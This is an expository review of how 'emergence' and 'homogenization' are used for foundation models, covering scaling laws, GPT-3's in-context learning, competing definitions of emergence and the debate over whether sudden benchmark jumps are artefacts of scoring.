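# Emergence and Homogenization in Foundation Models: What the Terms Mean and What Would Show Them

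## What foundation models are and where the two words come from

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on a broad body of data and that they or others then adapt to many uses. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples, but researchers have also built foundation models for images, speech, proteins and the behaviour of phone users. The name dates from 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a long survey of such models and their risks. The survey summed up the models' significance in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence roughly means that a system does things nobody built into it. Homogenization is the spread of the same methods and models across many applications. Some later authors treated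 the two as properties a model must show to count as a foundation model, which is a different claim and harder to support.

### Pre-training, adaptation and scale

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. For years, engineers usually built a network for a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, by paying people to label thousands of examples and training the network on them. They could avoid some of this labelling by starting from a network already trained on a large labelled collection such as ImageNet, a set of photographs, but people had to label that collection too.

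Self-supervised learning needs no labelling because the training task is made from the data itself. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in missing words in sentences. OpenAI's GPT models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The correct answers are already in the text, so the training data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens. Doing these tasks well takes more than grammar. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, give the example of a missing word for an apple's colour. To fill it in well, a network must have learned which colours apples come in and how common each one is.

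This first, general round of training is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Adaptation then fits the base model to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from that task, which changes the model's parameters. Other methods use less compute by keeping the base model frozen and training a small added component. With prompting, the user writes the task into the input, and nothing in the model changes.

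Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, rising to 4.6 if that probability were one in a hundred.

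Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that smooth curves fitted the results. Given enough data, a model with N parameters (leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers) has a loss of about

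L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where Nc is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. That is a small reward for a doubling, and it adds up slowly: by the same formula, halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar law holds for data, with an exponent of 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recipe for dividing computation between size and data in 2022. Why the loss should follow a power law at all was still unclear when *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) took up the question.

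A scaling law lets developers forecast a model's loss before they pay to train it, but not which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss. Much of the discussion of emergence in language models arose from this limitation.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and in-context learning

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it without fine-tuning, that is, without changing its parameters. The model received each task as a prompt and continued the text. The prompt took one of three forms: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit in the input window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

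This is in-context learning, and it worked unevenly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it reached 29.9% with examples, while a fine-tuned model about a sixteenth of its size reached 36.6%.

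Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million parameters up, each on 300 billion tokens. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often gained more from the examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, a prompt with fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%.

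GPT-3 became the standard illustration of emergence. Bommasani and colleagues describe its in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The first part is right, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but the second is too strong, at least for GPT-3. GPT-2's developers had already tried the method, with poor results (4% on Natural Questions), and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that the ability would grow with scale, which it did.

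### Two words and a history in three steps

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford say a system shows emergence when its behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This sense, unplanned emergence, involves neither size nor suddenness, unlike other senses of the word. They define homogenization as the "consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems" across many areas of use, and extend it to the sharing of the models themselves. They trace both through some thirty years of AI research.

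| Period | What emerges in training | What many applications come to share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features that predictions rest on | The network architecture, such as the convolutional network |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Advanced functions, such as in-context learning | The model itself, such as GPT-3 |

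Before machine learning, the first period, programmers wrote out how to solve each problem. Machine learning let an algorithm infer the rule from examples, and the same algorithm could serve many applications. Logistic regression, for instance, computes a probability from a weighted list of features, whatever those features measure. People still had to devise the features. For images and language, experts wrote programs to turn raw pixels or sentences into features the algorithm could use. Deep neural networks learned their own features from raw data such as pixels, so engineers could use one architecture where they had needed a separate pipeline for each application.

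The third step depends on scale and on transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task for another. Better hardware, more data and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of many processors working in parallel, made the scale possible. Bommasani and colleagues put the turning point at BERT, largely for sociological reasons. Before 2019, self-supervised language models were one specialty within language processing, but afterwards almost every leading system in the field was adapted from BERT or one of a few models like it. People now shared the trained model itself, including its parameters, so an improvement or a defect in it could reach every application.

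This history gives no threshold at which a system begins to have either property. Both are matters of degree, and both words already apply to logistic regression. The examples for the third period also don't fit together very well. The period begins with BERT, which people used by fine-tuning it, but the table's example of emergence for that period is in-context learning.

### From significance to definition

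The Stanford report defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. The definition mentions neither emergence nor homogenization. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a follow-up to the report, Bommasani and Liang repeat the definition and then introduce the two words. They write that the models show surprising emergent capabilities and "incentivize homogenization", in that developers keep reusing the same few models. However, a model can give developers this incentive without any of them acting on it.

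The drift began early, with *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022), which condensed the Stanford report and listed five characteristics from which the models' "foundational character" stems: better performance, adaptability, the need for resources, homogenization and emergent behaviour. *Graph Foundation Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) went further. It said that a foundation model for graphs (networks of nodes and edges, such as social networks or molecules) is "expected to have two key characteristics", emergence and homogenization. Such models were still largely a prospect at the time. The paper's formal definition, just above that sentence, doesn't include either characteristic.

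A year later, *Computer Audition* (2024), a survey of machine hearing, traced the requirement to the Stanford abstract. It quotes a sentence about emergent capabilities and the incentive to homogenize, and infers that foundation models must exhibit both "according to their original definition". But that sentence describes effects of the models' scale and usefulness, and the definition is elsewhere. The survey then applies the two tests to PANNs, a family of networks pre-trained to recognise sounds, and to wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. Both models pass the homogenization test, because people build on them so widely, but fail the emergence test, because they need fine-tuning. BERT would fail the emergence test for the same reason, although Bommasani and colleagues name it first among their examples of foundation models.

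*Foundation models*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, states: "Two properties define the category." Duarte and colleagues call emergence, homogenization and scalability "critical properties", which they say people use to judge a foundation model's quality.

*BehaveGPT* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a model that predicts what phone users will do next, stays closer to the Stanford wording. It still refers to the "significance" of foundation models, but it describes emergence as the development of unanticipated capabilities. A few lines later, it lists the ability to develop new capabilities as one of the "key traits" that foundation models share. Its experiments concern the other traits. They measure how the loss falls with more data and more parameters, and how well the model transfers to other datasets and, after fine-tuning, to kinds of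 behaviour absent from its pre-training. None of them tests for an ability that the model was not trained to have.

Many papers do not require a foundation model to show emergence and homogenization. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) both use the Stanford definition and omit the two properties. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) treats that definition as a description of transfer learning, which is not new, and asks for a testable criterion, that the pre-trained representation improve results on a later task. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on the ability to do any task in a domain without further training, and therefore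 excludes BERT.

### What a test demands

A historical observation needs no pass mark. A test does, and neither word supplies one.

Consolidation is a property of a field, and showing it requires counting who uses which models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), for example, lists 1,629 foundation models and about 1.4 million citations of them in scientific papers, and labels each citation by whether and how the citing authors used the model. A new model has no users on the day of its release, so its developers cannot show consolidation then, however good the model is. They can show that it handles many tasks, and Liu and colleagues accordingly take homogenization to mean that one model applies to different formats of graph task. That is a reasonable goal, but it adds little to the definition, which already requires a similar adaptability.

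The change of use also makes homogenization a mark of quality, which obscures its liability. Bommasani and colleagues presented homogenization as a source of leverage but also a liability, because shared models create single points of failure.

Emergence has the opposite problem. In the 2021 sense, almost every model qualifies, because any trained network does things that nobody wrote out by hand. A stricter test usually requires a new ability that appears as the model gets larger, which means training the model at several sizes and comparing the results. Choosing the ability in advance is also awkward. Liu and colleagues list the abilities they hope to see in graph models: in-context learning, step-by-step reasoning over graphs, and generating graphs without examples. A team that designs its training to produce in-context learning may well succeed, but it will have explicitly constructed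 an ability that was supposed to arise on its own.

Developers of new models have noticed the difficulty. *Topology Only Pre-Training* (2023) presents a set of pre-trained graph models and says they satisfy Liu and colleagues' broad definition. It describes the two further properties as "less easy to demonstrate" and leaves them to future research. The best parallel it offers for its models is BERT, which is small by current standards and normally needs fine-tuning before it does well.

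## What "emergence" can mean

Whether a team can demonstrate emergence depends on how it defines the word. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) identifies four uses in research on large language models (LLMs). Some researchers call a property emergent if the model wasn't trained for it. Others mean nearly the opposite, that the model learned the property from its training data. Others mean a property that large models have and small ones lack, and some add that it must appear suddenly and unpredictably.

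As Rogers and Luccioni point out, a property learned from data is just a learned property, and it needs no special word. The other uses of "emergence" do refer to something distinct. In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, the word can also mean the appearance of a simpler description that is enough to predict a system. These uses make claims about different things, and different evidence would refute them.

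### Unplanned emergence

In the Stanford report's sense, a behaviour is emergent if training induced it and nobody constructed it. This is a property of a single model and how it was made, so two models that translate French equally well can differ in this respect. If a network picked up translation from ordinary web text, the ability is unplanned. If its developers trained it on a million pairs of translated sentences, they aimed for the ability, and only the method is unplanned. A claim that a behaviour is emergent in this sense fails if the training records show that the developers aimed for it.

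"Not trained for" can also be a claim about the data, which is much harder to establish. Rogers and Luccioni separate two readings. The weak one counts a property as emergent if the developers did not know they were training for it. ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves would qualify, even though the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni write that this reading makes training a language model "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

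On the strict reading, a property is emergent only if the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned it. If a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside the company can check this. Even for open models, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for tracing an output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. Searching the training data for exact copies of a test question is not enough, because the data may contain a very similar question. Rogers and Luccioni concluded that there was no evidence for emergence in the strict sense.

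That conclusion doesn't touch the 2021 sense, which never required the data to be silent and for that reason excludes very little.

### Emergence with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Emergence in this sense is a property of a family of models that differ in size, not of any single model. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) criticizes this definition by imagining a world in which developers only ever built large models. Nobody there would know that small models lack certain abilities, so nobody could call those abilities emergent, even though the large models would be the same as ours.

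To refute the claim that an ability is emergent, one has to find a smaller model that has it, but the result depends on which smaller models count. Wei and colleagues describe how fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon induced the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design. The claim therefore holds for the original model family but not for instruction-following in general. Wei and colleagues accept this, and say that better data or training could lower the size at which an ability appears.

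The scale at which an ability is said to emerge also depends on how well a model must perform to count as having it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures from an earlier survey in which models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. It describes the 13-billion model as only slightly better than the smallest and places the sudden change at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues list the ability as emerging at 13 billion. Their criterion is performance well above chance, which 8% easily meets because the sum of two three-digit numbers has some 1,800 possible values. But getting 8% of sums right would not ordinarily count as being able to add.

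The absence of an ability in small models does not show that large models do anything new in kind. Rogers and Luccioni note that if the training data included examples like the test questions, a larger model would do better simply because it has more capacity to learn them.

### Abrupt and unpredictable emergence

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as those that small models lack, and conclude that "they cannot be predicted" by extrapolating from small models. This does not follow from the definition, because an ability that is still absent may be predictable if some measurable quantity is rising towards the level at which the ability appears. Similarly, a river does not flood until it reaches the top of its bank, but forecasters can use an upstream gauge to predict when it will.

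In the public review of their paper, which Havlík quotes, Wei and colleagues say that many abilities "arise smoothly" with scale and are therefore not emergent. The one-sentence definition requires only that an ability be missing from the smallest models and present in the largest, which can be true of an ability that arises smoothly. Wei and colleagues were using a narrower sense, in which the ability must also appear suddenly.

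Abruptness is a property of a curve that plots performance against size for a family of models, or against time for a single training run. The curve's shape depends on the measure of success and the spacing of the points. Models of intermediate size with intermediate scores would refute a claimed jump. Rogers and Luccioni suspect that this would often happen, since the usual sizes of 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters leave wide gaps. There is a separate dispute about how far the choice of measure creates the jumps.

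Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecaster as well as the curve, and a correct advance forecast refutes the claim that it is. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the idea of emergence but allows that a curve with enough points might be smooth. Wei argues that the curve would still be flat up to some size, so nobody could foresee the rise by extending the flat part. Wei contrasts such abilities with GPT-4's loss on some evaluations. OpenAI could predict that loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but half the computation was not enough to predict other behaviours.

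Rogers and Luccioni reply that GPT-4's developers knew which evaluation they would be forecasting and had worked to make it predictable, while nobody had prepared forecasts for the tests on which the jumps appeared. Some of the difference in predictability may therefore come from the effort put into forecasting. This also means that an ability can stop being emergent in this sense when forecasting improves, even if no model changes.

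### Coarse-grained emergence

Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that scientists could use those laws to work out how large systems behave. An ammonia molecule, a pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out some 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms obeys the same laws but never turns inside out, and chemists describe it by a fixed left- or right-handed shape. Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that understanding them takes new concepts.

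Krakauer and colleagues, two complexity scientists and a neuroscientist, think that most writing on language models overlooks this argument. For them, the minimum sign of emergence is a coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic details with a few summary variables that still predict what the system will do. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to calculate how it flows, without tracking individual molecules. The summary variables "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once engineers know these variables, information about the molecules adds nothing they need.

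Emergence in this sense is a property of a description of a system and of the internal organisation that makes that description possible. In a language model, the microscopic details are the parameters and the activations, which are the numbers passed between parts of the network as it runs. A successful coarse-graining would be a small set of internal variables that can replace these details in predicting the model's behaviour. The claim of emergence would fail if the variables predicted the behaviour badly, or if changing them inside the model did not change the behaviour.

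Krakauer and colleagues give five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same kind brings a new internal organisation, which a shorter description can capture.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly as some control variable moves, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
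3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The system finds a small internal "alphabet" whose elements combine to encode the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation.** What the system acquired for one task also serves for different ones.

A model could meet the last of the five conditions, as worded, through its outward behaviour alone. But Krakauer and colleagues insist elsewhere on a coarse-grained internal mechanism, so the conditions make more sense as places to look for that mechanism than as five separate ways to establish emergence.

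The evidence they found in neural networks is suggestive but incomplete. They reject double descent as evidence, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They are more impressed by Guth and Ménard's work in preparation on an image network, where the peak in error coincides with a change in the statistical pattern of the learned weights.

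Krakauer and colleagues' main language-model example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which would be a compact model of the data. But a later study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also think the evidence that the network uses this representation to choose its moves is weak, and they don't consider the case settled.

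### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Claims of emergence must meet a stricter standard for language models than for crystals because their structure comes from different sources. When enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, they form quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed the atoms to do this. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out", meaning that complex structure arises from simple, near-identical parts following simple rules.

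Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems. They extract facts and rules from a complicated environment, and evolution or learning adjusts their parts one by one. A complex result is less surprising in these systems because so much complexity went in. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its data and would neither make nor need a summary.

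Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Birds that avoid crowding each other, match direction and stay close form a flock that avoids obstacles together, and a few variables describe the flock. But a claim of emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the global property. Outward behaviour is not enough to show emergence, since training may have instilled that behaviour piece by piece.

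Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider a jump in benchmark scores neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. It is not necessary because a coarse description can be valid without any sudden change, as with flowing water. OthelloGPT's apparent representation of the board did not appear at a threshold in model size either.

A sudden jump in performance isn't sufficient to show emergence because it can have an ordinary cause. A program missing its final control loop does nothing useful until a programmer adds it. Some researchers also doubt the comparison with phase transitions in physics. Temperature is a single quantity, but "scale" on a graph of model performance stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of human text, or both. A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the network's internal organisation changed at that point.

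### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is extremely capable, but engineers built in each of its functions, and it cannot modify one to solve a new kind of problem. They describe intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, or doing "more with less". For example, physicists extended the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics by analogy. Krakauer and colleagues think language models show emergent capability at best.

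One of their examples is an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned to pair arbitrary symbols, with different pairings in different contexts. Both species could learn the hidden context by trial and error, and the hippocampus, a part of the brain, came to represent it with a similar structure. Humans could also form that structure within minutes of hearing a verbal explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has shown instruction having this effect in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious candidate, since a sentence in a prompt can set GPT-3 to a new task, but it would count only if the instruction also reorganised the model's internal representations in a comparable way.

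In 2026, after Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell published their paper, AI systems proved open problems in mathematics. These proofs are strong evidence of capability, and they remove one of the doubts raised in the paper about benchmark results, because no model can have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. But a proof does not show what representations produced it, or whether the system worked from a few general ideas or by a very large search.

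### Whether the standard is too strict

One reply is that the complexity scientists have answered a different question. Wei cares about what models can do for their users, and someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, whatever happens inside the network. Wei also wants to predict emergent behaviour because it can bring risks, and a dangerous ability is just as dangerous without a tidy internal mechanism. The behavioural senses of "emergence" are the right ones for forecasting. They become misleading when an author infers from a jump in scores that the network has reorganised itself.

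The mechanistic standard is also hard to meet in practice. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt it in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and ask whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit makes the weights unnecessary for predicting it. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested, so it is unknown whether they meet the standard.

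Havlík rejects the need for a coarse-grained description. The essay agrees that benchmark curves are the wrong place to look for emergence, and calls Wei and colleagues' definition "too phenomenological". It relies on the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence, which holds that a system's large-scale state is emergent if the only way to derive it from the parts is to simulate the system. Havlík argues that neural networks fit this definition because each unit does simple arithmetic, but nobody can analytically derive the network's abilities from its units. In one experiment that the essay cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered training as much as using a new set of random weights.

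If researchers found a compact circuit for addition in a network, Krakauer and colleagues would count it as evidence that addition is emergent. Havlík would say the network's abilities were emergent before the discovery, and that describing the circuit would not let anyone deduce them from individual neurons.

Havlík's view makes emergence easier to establish but much less informative. Rogers and Luccioni accept that something like the philosophers' notion applies to language models, because researchers cannot currently explain from a model's weights what it encodes. They add that it also applies to most deep learning models, including a small network that sorts favourable from unfavourable text. Emergence in this sense therefore cannot distinguish foundation models from their predecessors.

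### Attempts at a formal definition

Several groups have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, compare how information passes through a network for a whole phrase and for its separate tokens. Their measure for layer l is

E(l) = MI(whole phrase) − average MI(single tokens)

where MI is the mutual information between a representation as it enters the layer and as it leaves, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the phrase "large language model", they run each word through the network alone, then run the full phrase and take the representation of its last word, which can draw on all three. A positive value means that the layer reduces uncertainty more for the phrase than for the words on their own.

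Chen and colleagues say that their sense of emergence and emergence with scale have "entirely different meanings", although their measure rose steeply with model size on eight arithmetic tasks. They also do not search for a coarse description. They stipulate that the last word's representation is the macroscopic variable and do not test whether it could replace the details of the network.

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write performance as a function of data, model size and training steps, and say that emergent intelligence occurs only if this function approaches a limit as all three grow without bound. They prove that the limiting architecture exists under two main conditions. Beyond some depth, no block of the network may increase the distance between two inputs, and successive blocks must settle towards a fixed operation quickly enough. By their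 analysis, designs like GPT-2's qualify, but designs like GPT-1's do not. The definition does not cover which abilities appear or at what finite size, which is what people who train models want to know. It also does not guarantee that performance at the limit is good.

Category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, has produced two proposals. *A Categorical Framework for Quantifying Emergent Effects in Network Topology* (2023) calls a system emergent if, for some parts s₁ and s₂,

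Φ(s₁ ∨ s₂) ≠ Φ(s₁) ∨ Φ(s₂)

where ∨ joins two parts and Φ stands for what an observer records. Suppose that one map shows a road from A to B, another shows a road from B to C, and the observer records only which towns one can reach from A. The joined map adds C, which neither map yields alone. This captures interaction between parts but leaves out whether the result is an improvement. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, object that a cascading failure would qualify too.

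Liu and Zhang's definition requires that a coarse-graining be of a kind the field accepts, do more than rename things, and improve a chosen attribute. In their example, merging 450 nodes into 9 communities raises three measures of cohesion in one network and lowers all three in another, so only the first counts as emergence. They leave the choice of attribute to each scientific community. Much of the disagreement about emergence in language models is over that choice.

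### Four cases

The senses come apart when applied to the same examples.

| Case | Unplanned | With scale | Abrupt or unpredictable | Coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning in GPT-3 | Yes: the training task was next-token prediction, though the developers expected the ability to grow | In degree: GPT-2 did it, but poorly | Mostly no: scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly | Unknown from test scores |
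| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes, unless sums in the training text rule it out | Yes | Apparently, for exact answers at the sizes tested; disputed | Unknown: a score does not reveal the method |
| A pocket calculator | No | Does not apply: there is no family of sizes | No | The rules of arithmetic predict it without its circuits, but engineers designed it that way |
| An ability that improves smoothly but was never trained for | Yes | Only if the smallest models lack it | No | Open: a smooth rise does not count against it |

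The calculator is a difficult case for the coarse-grained sense of emergence. Arithmetic is an excellent coarse-grained description of it, since anyone who knows arithmetic can predict the display without knowing about the transistors. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that every engineered system has to screen off microscopic detail in this way. They exclude the calculator because its behaviour was a target of design, which brings a condition about planning back into their account. Language models fall between the calculator and the quartz crystal. Nobody wrote a procedure for addition into GPT-3, but its developers trained it to predict text, and some of that text contains sums.

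## Whether sudden jumps in language models come from how they are measured

GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers seems to develop abruptly, but the usual test counts only exactly correct sums, so a model that gets most digits right scores no better than one that gets none right. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many reported jumps come from such scoring rules and how many from the models.

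### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues started the argument with a survey of published results. Their main examples came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google and DeepMind's LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. For each task, they plotted the score against the amount of computation used in training. They counted an ability as emergent if the score stayed near random guessing up to some size and then rose well above it.

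The arithmetic test comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. It covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. Computation alone did not determine when the jump occurred, since Google's 29-billion-parameter LaMDA still scored close to zero after training with about as much computation as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

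On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A plateau at chance can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training task was at fault. But PaLM, which has broadly the same design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

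Two of the survey's authors also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, and found 58 on which scores rose smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Sudden rises were therefore common, but most tasks did not show them. The sorting also took some judgement. For example, they classed a task about the periodic table as smooth, although BIG-Bench's creators had picked it out for its sudden improvement.

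Wei and colleagues also checked whether scoring could explain the jumps. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell as the models got larger, even while accuracy was still near chance, so the small models were improving in a way that accuracy did not measure. They still called the six abilities emergent, because the falling loss did not show when accuracy would rise.

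### How steady progress can look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this kind of observation into a general objection. They argued that a model family's token-by-token predictions can improve steadily while the researcher's choice of score makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

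loss(N) = (N / c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is below zero. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

which climbs smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens, and the chance of getting each one right does not depend on the others, then the chance of getting the whole answer right is about

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves. For an answer of five tokens it gives these values:

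| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.60 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The chance that each token is correct rises by similar amounts from row to row, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Exact accuracy stays low for the first two rows but then rises sharply.

A small test set makes jumps look more sudden than they are. A model that gets 1% of sums right has a better than one-in-three chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, and it would seem to lack the ability altogether. The wide gaps between model sizes that Rogers and Luccioni noted also make jumps look more sudden.

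Multiple-choice tests usually need only one token, so answer length can't explain jumps in their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to a threshold. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.45 leaves the grade at 0. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole benchmark. Different questions should cross their thresholds at different model sizes, which would make the average climb gradually. The average jumps only if many questions cross at similar sizes, and the threshold does not explain why they would.

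We can roughly check GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition by running the formula backwards. The scores were 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The loss over the whole answer is the negative logarithm of accuracy, which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. Between the first two models, the loss falls by a factor of 1.8 while the number of parameters grows by a factor of 2.2. Between the last two, the loss falls by a factor of 11 while the number of parameters grows by a factor of 13. One power law, with an exponent between 0.8 and 0.9, roughly fits both steps, so these scores are no evidence of a break at 175 billion parameters.

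But that exponent is more than ten times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text. With an exponent of 0.076, going from 8% to 80% would take some 70 trillion times as many parameters. Part of the difference is expected, since a sum has one right answer and nobody can fully predict ordinary text. Still, the scoring rule explains only why a fast, steady improvement looked like a jump, not why GPT-3 improved so fast at addition.

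### Testing the explanation on language models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, because OpenAI let outsiders query four of its models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two worked examples in each prompt, and scored the same outputs in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy stayed flat and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved gradually.

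Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring could have changed the shape of the curve. However, four model sizes are too few to establish that shape, especially with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. Berti and colleagues also point out that some edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match with their formula by eye, without a statistical test.

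They then generated more test problems so that they could measure very low accuracies. Every model scored above chance on both tasks, even with exact scoring, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts. The smaller models therefore had the ability to a slight degree, but the earlier tests were too small to detect it.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jump went away. The new graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a steep rise look gentler, and accuracy on longer answers still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% over roughly the last tenfold increase in model size. They are right that the rise is large, but the formula shows that a smooth change in the chance of getting each token right is enough to produce a large rise.

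OpenAI's models were unusual in being open to outside queries, so for other families Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. If the models were responsible for the jumps, they reasoned, the jumps should appear under every reasonable measure. They used an emergence score that BIG-Bench's creators had proposed:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step

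where the typical step is the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring model sizes. The score is positive if performance rises with size, and it is large if most steps are small and one is very big. At most 5 of 39 measures showed possible emergence. In the list of emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from two measures, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

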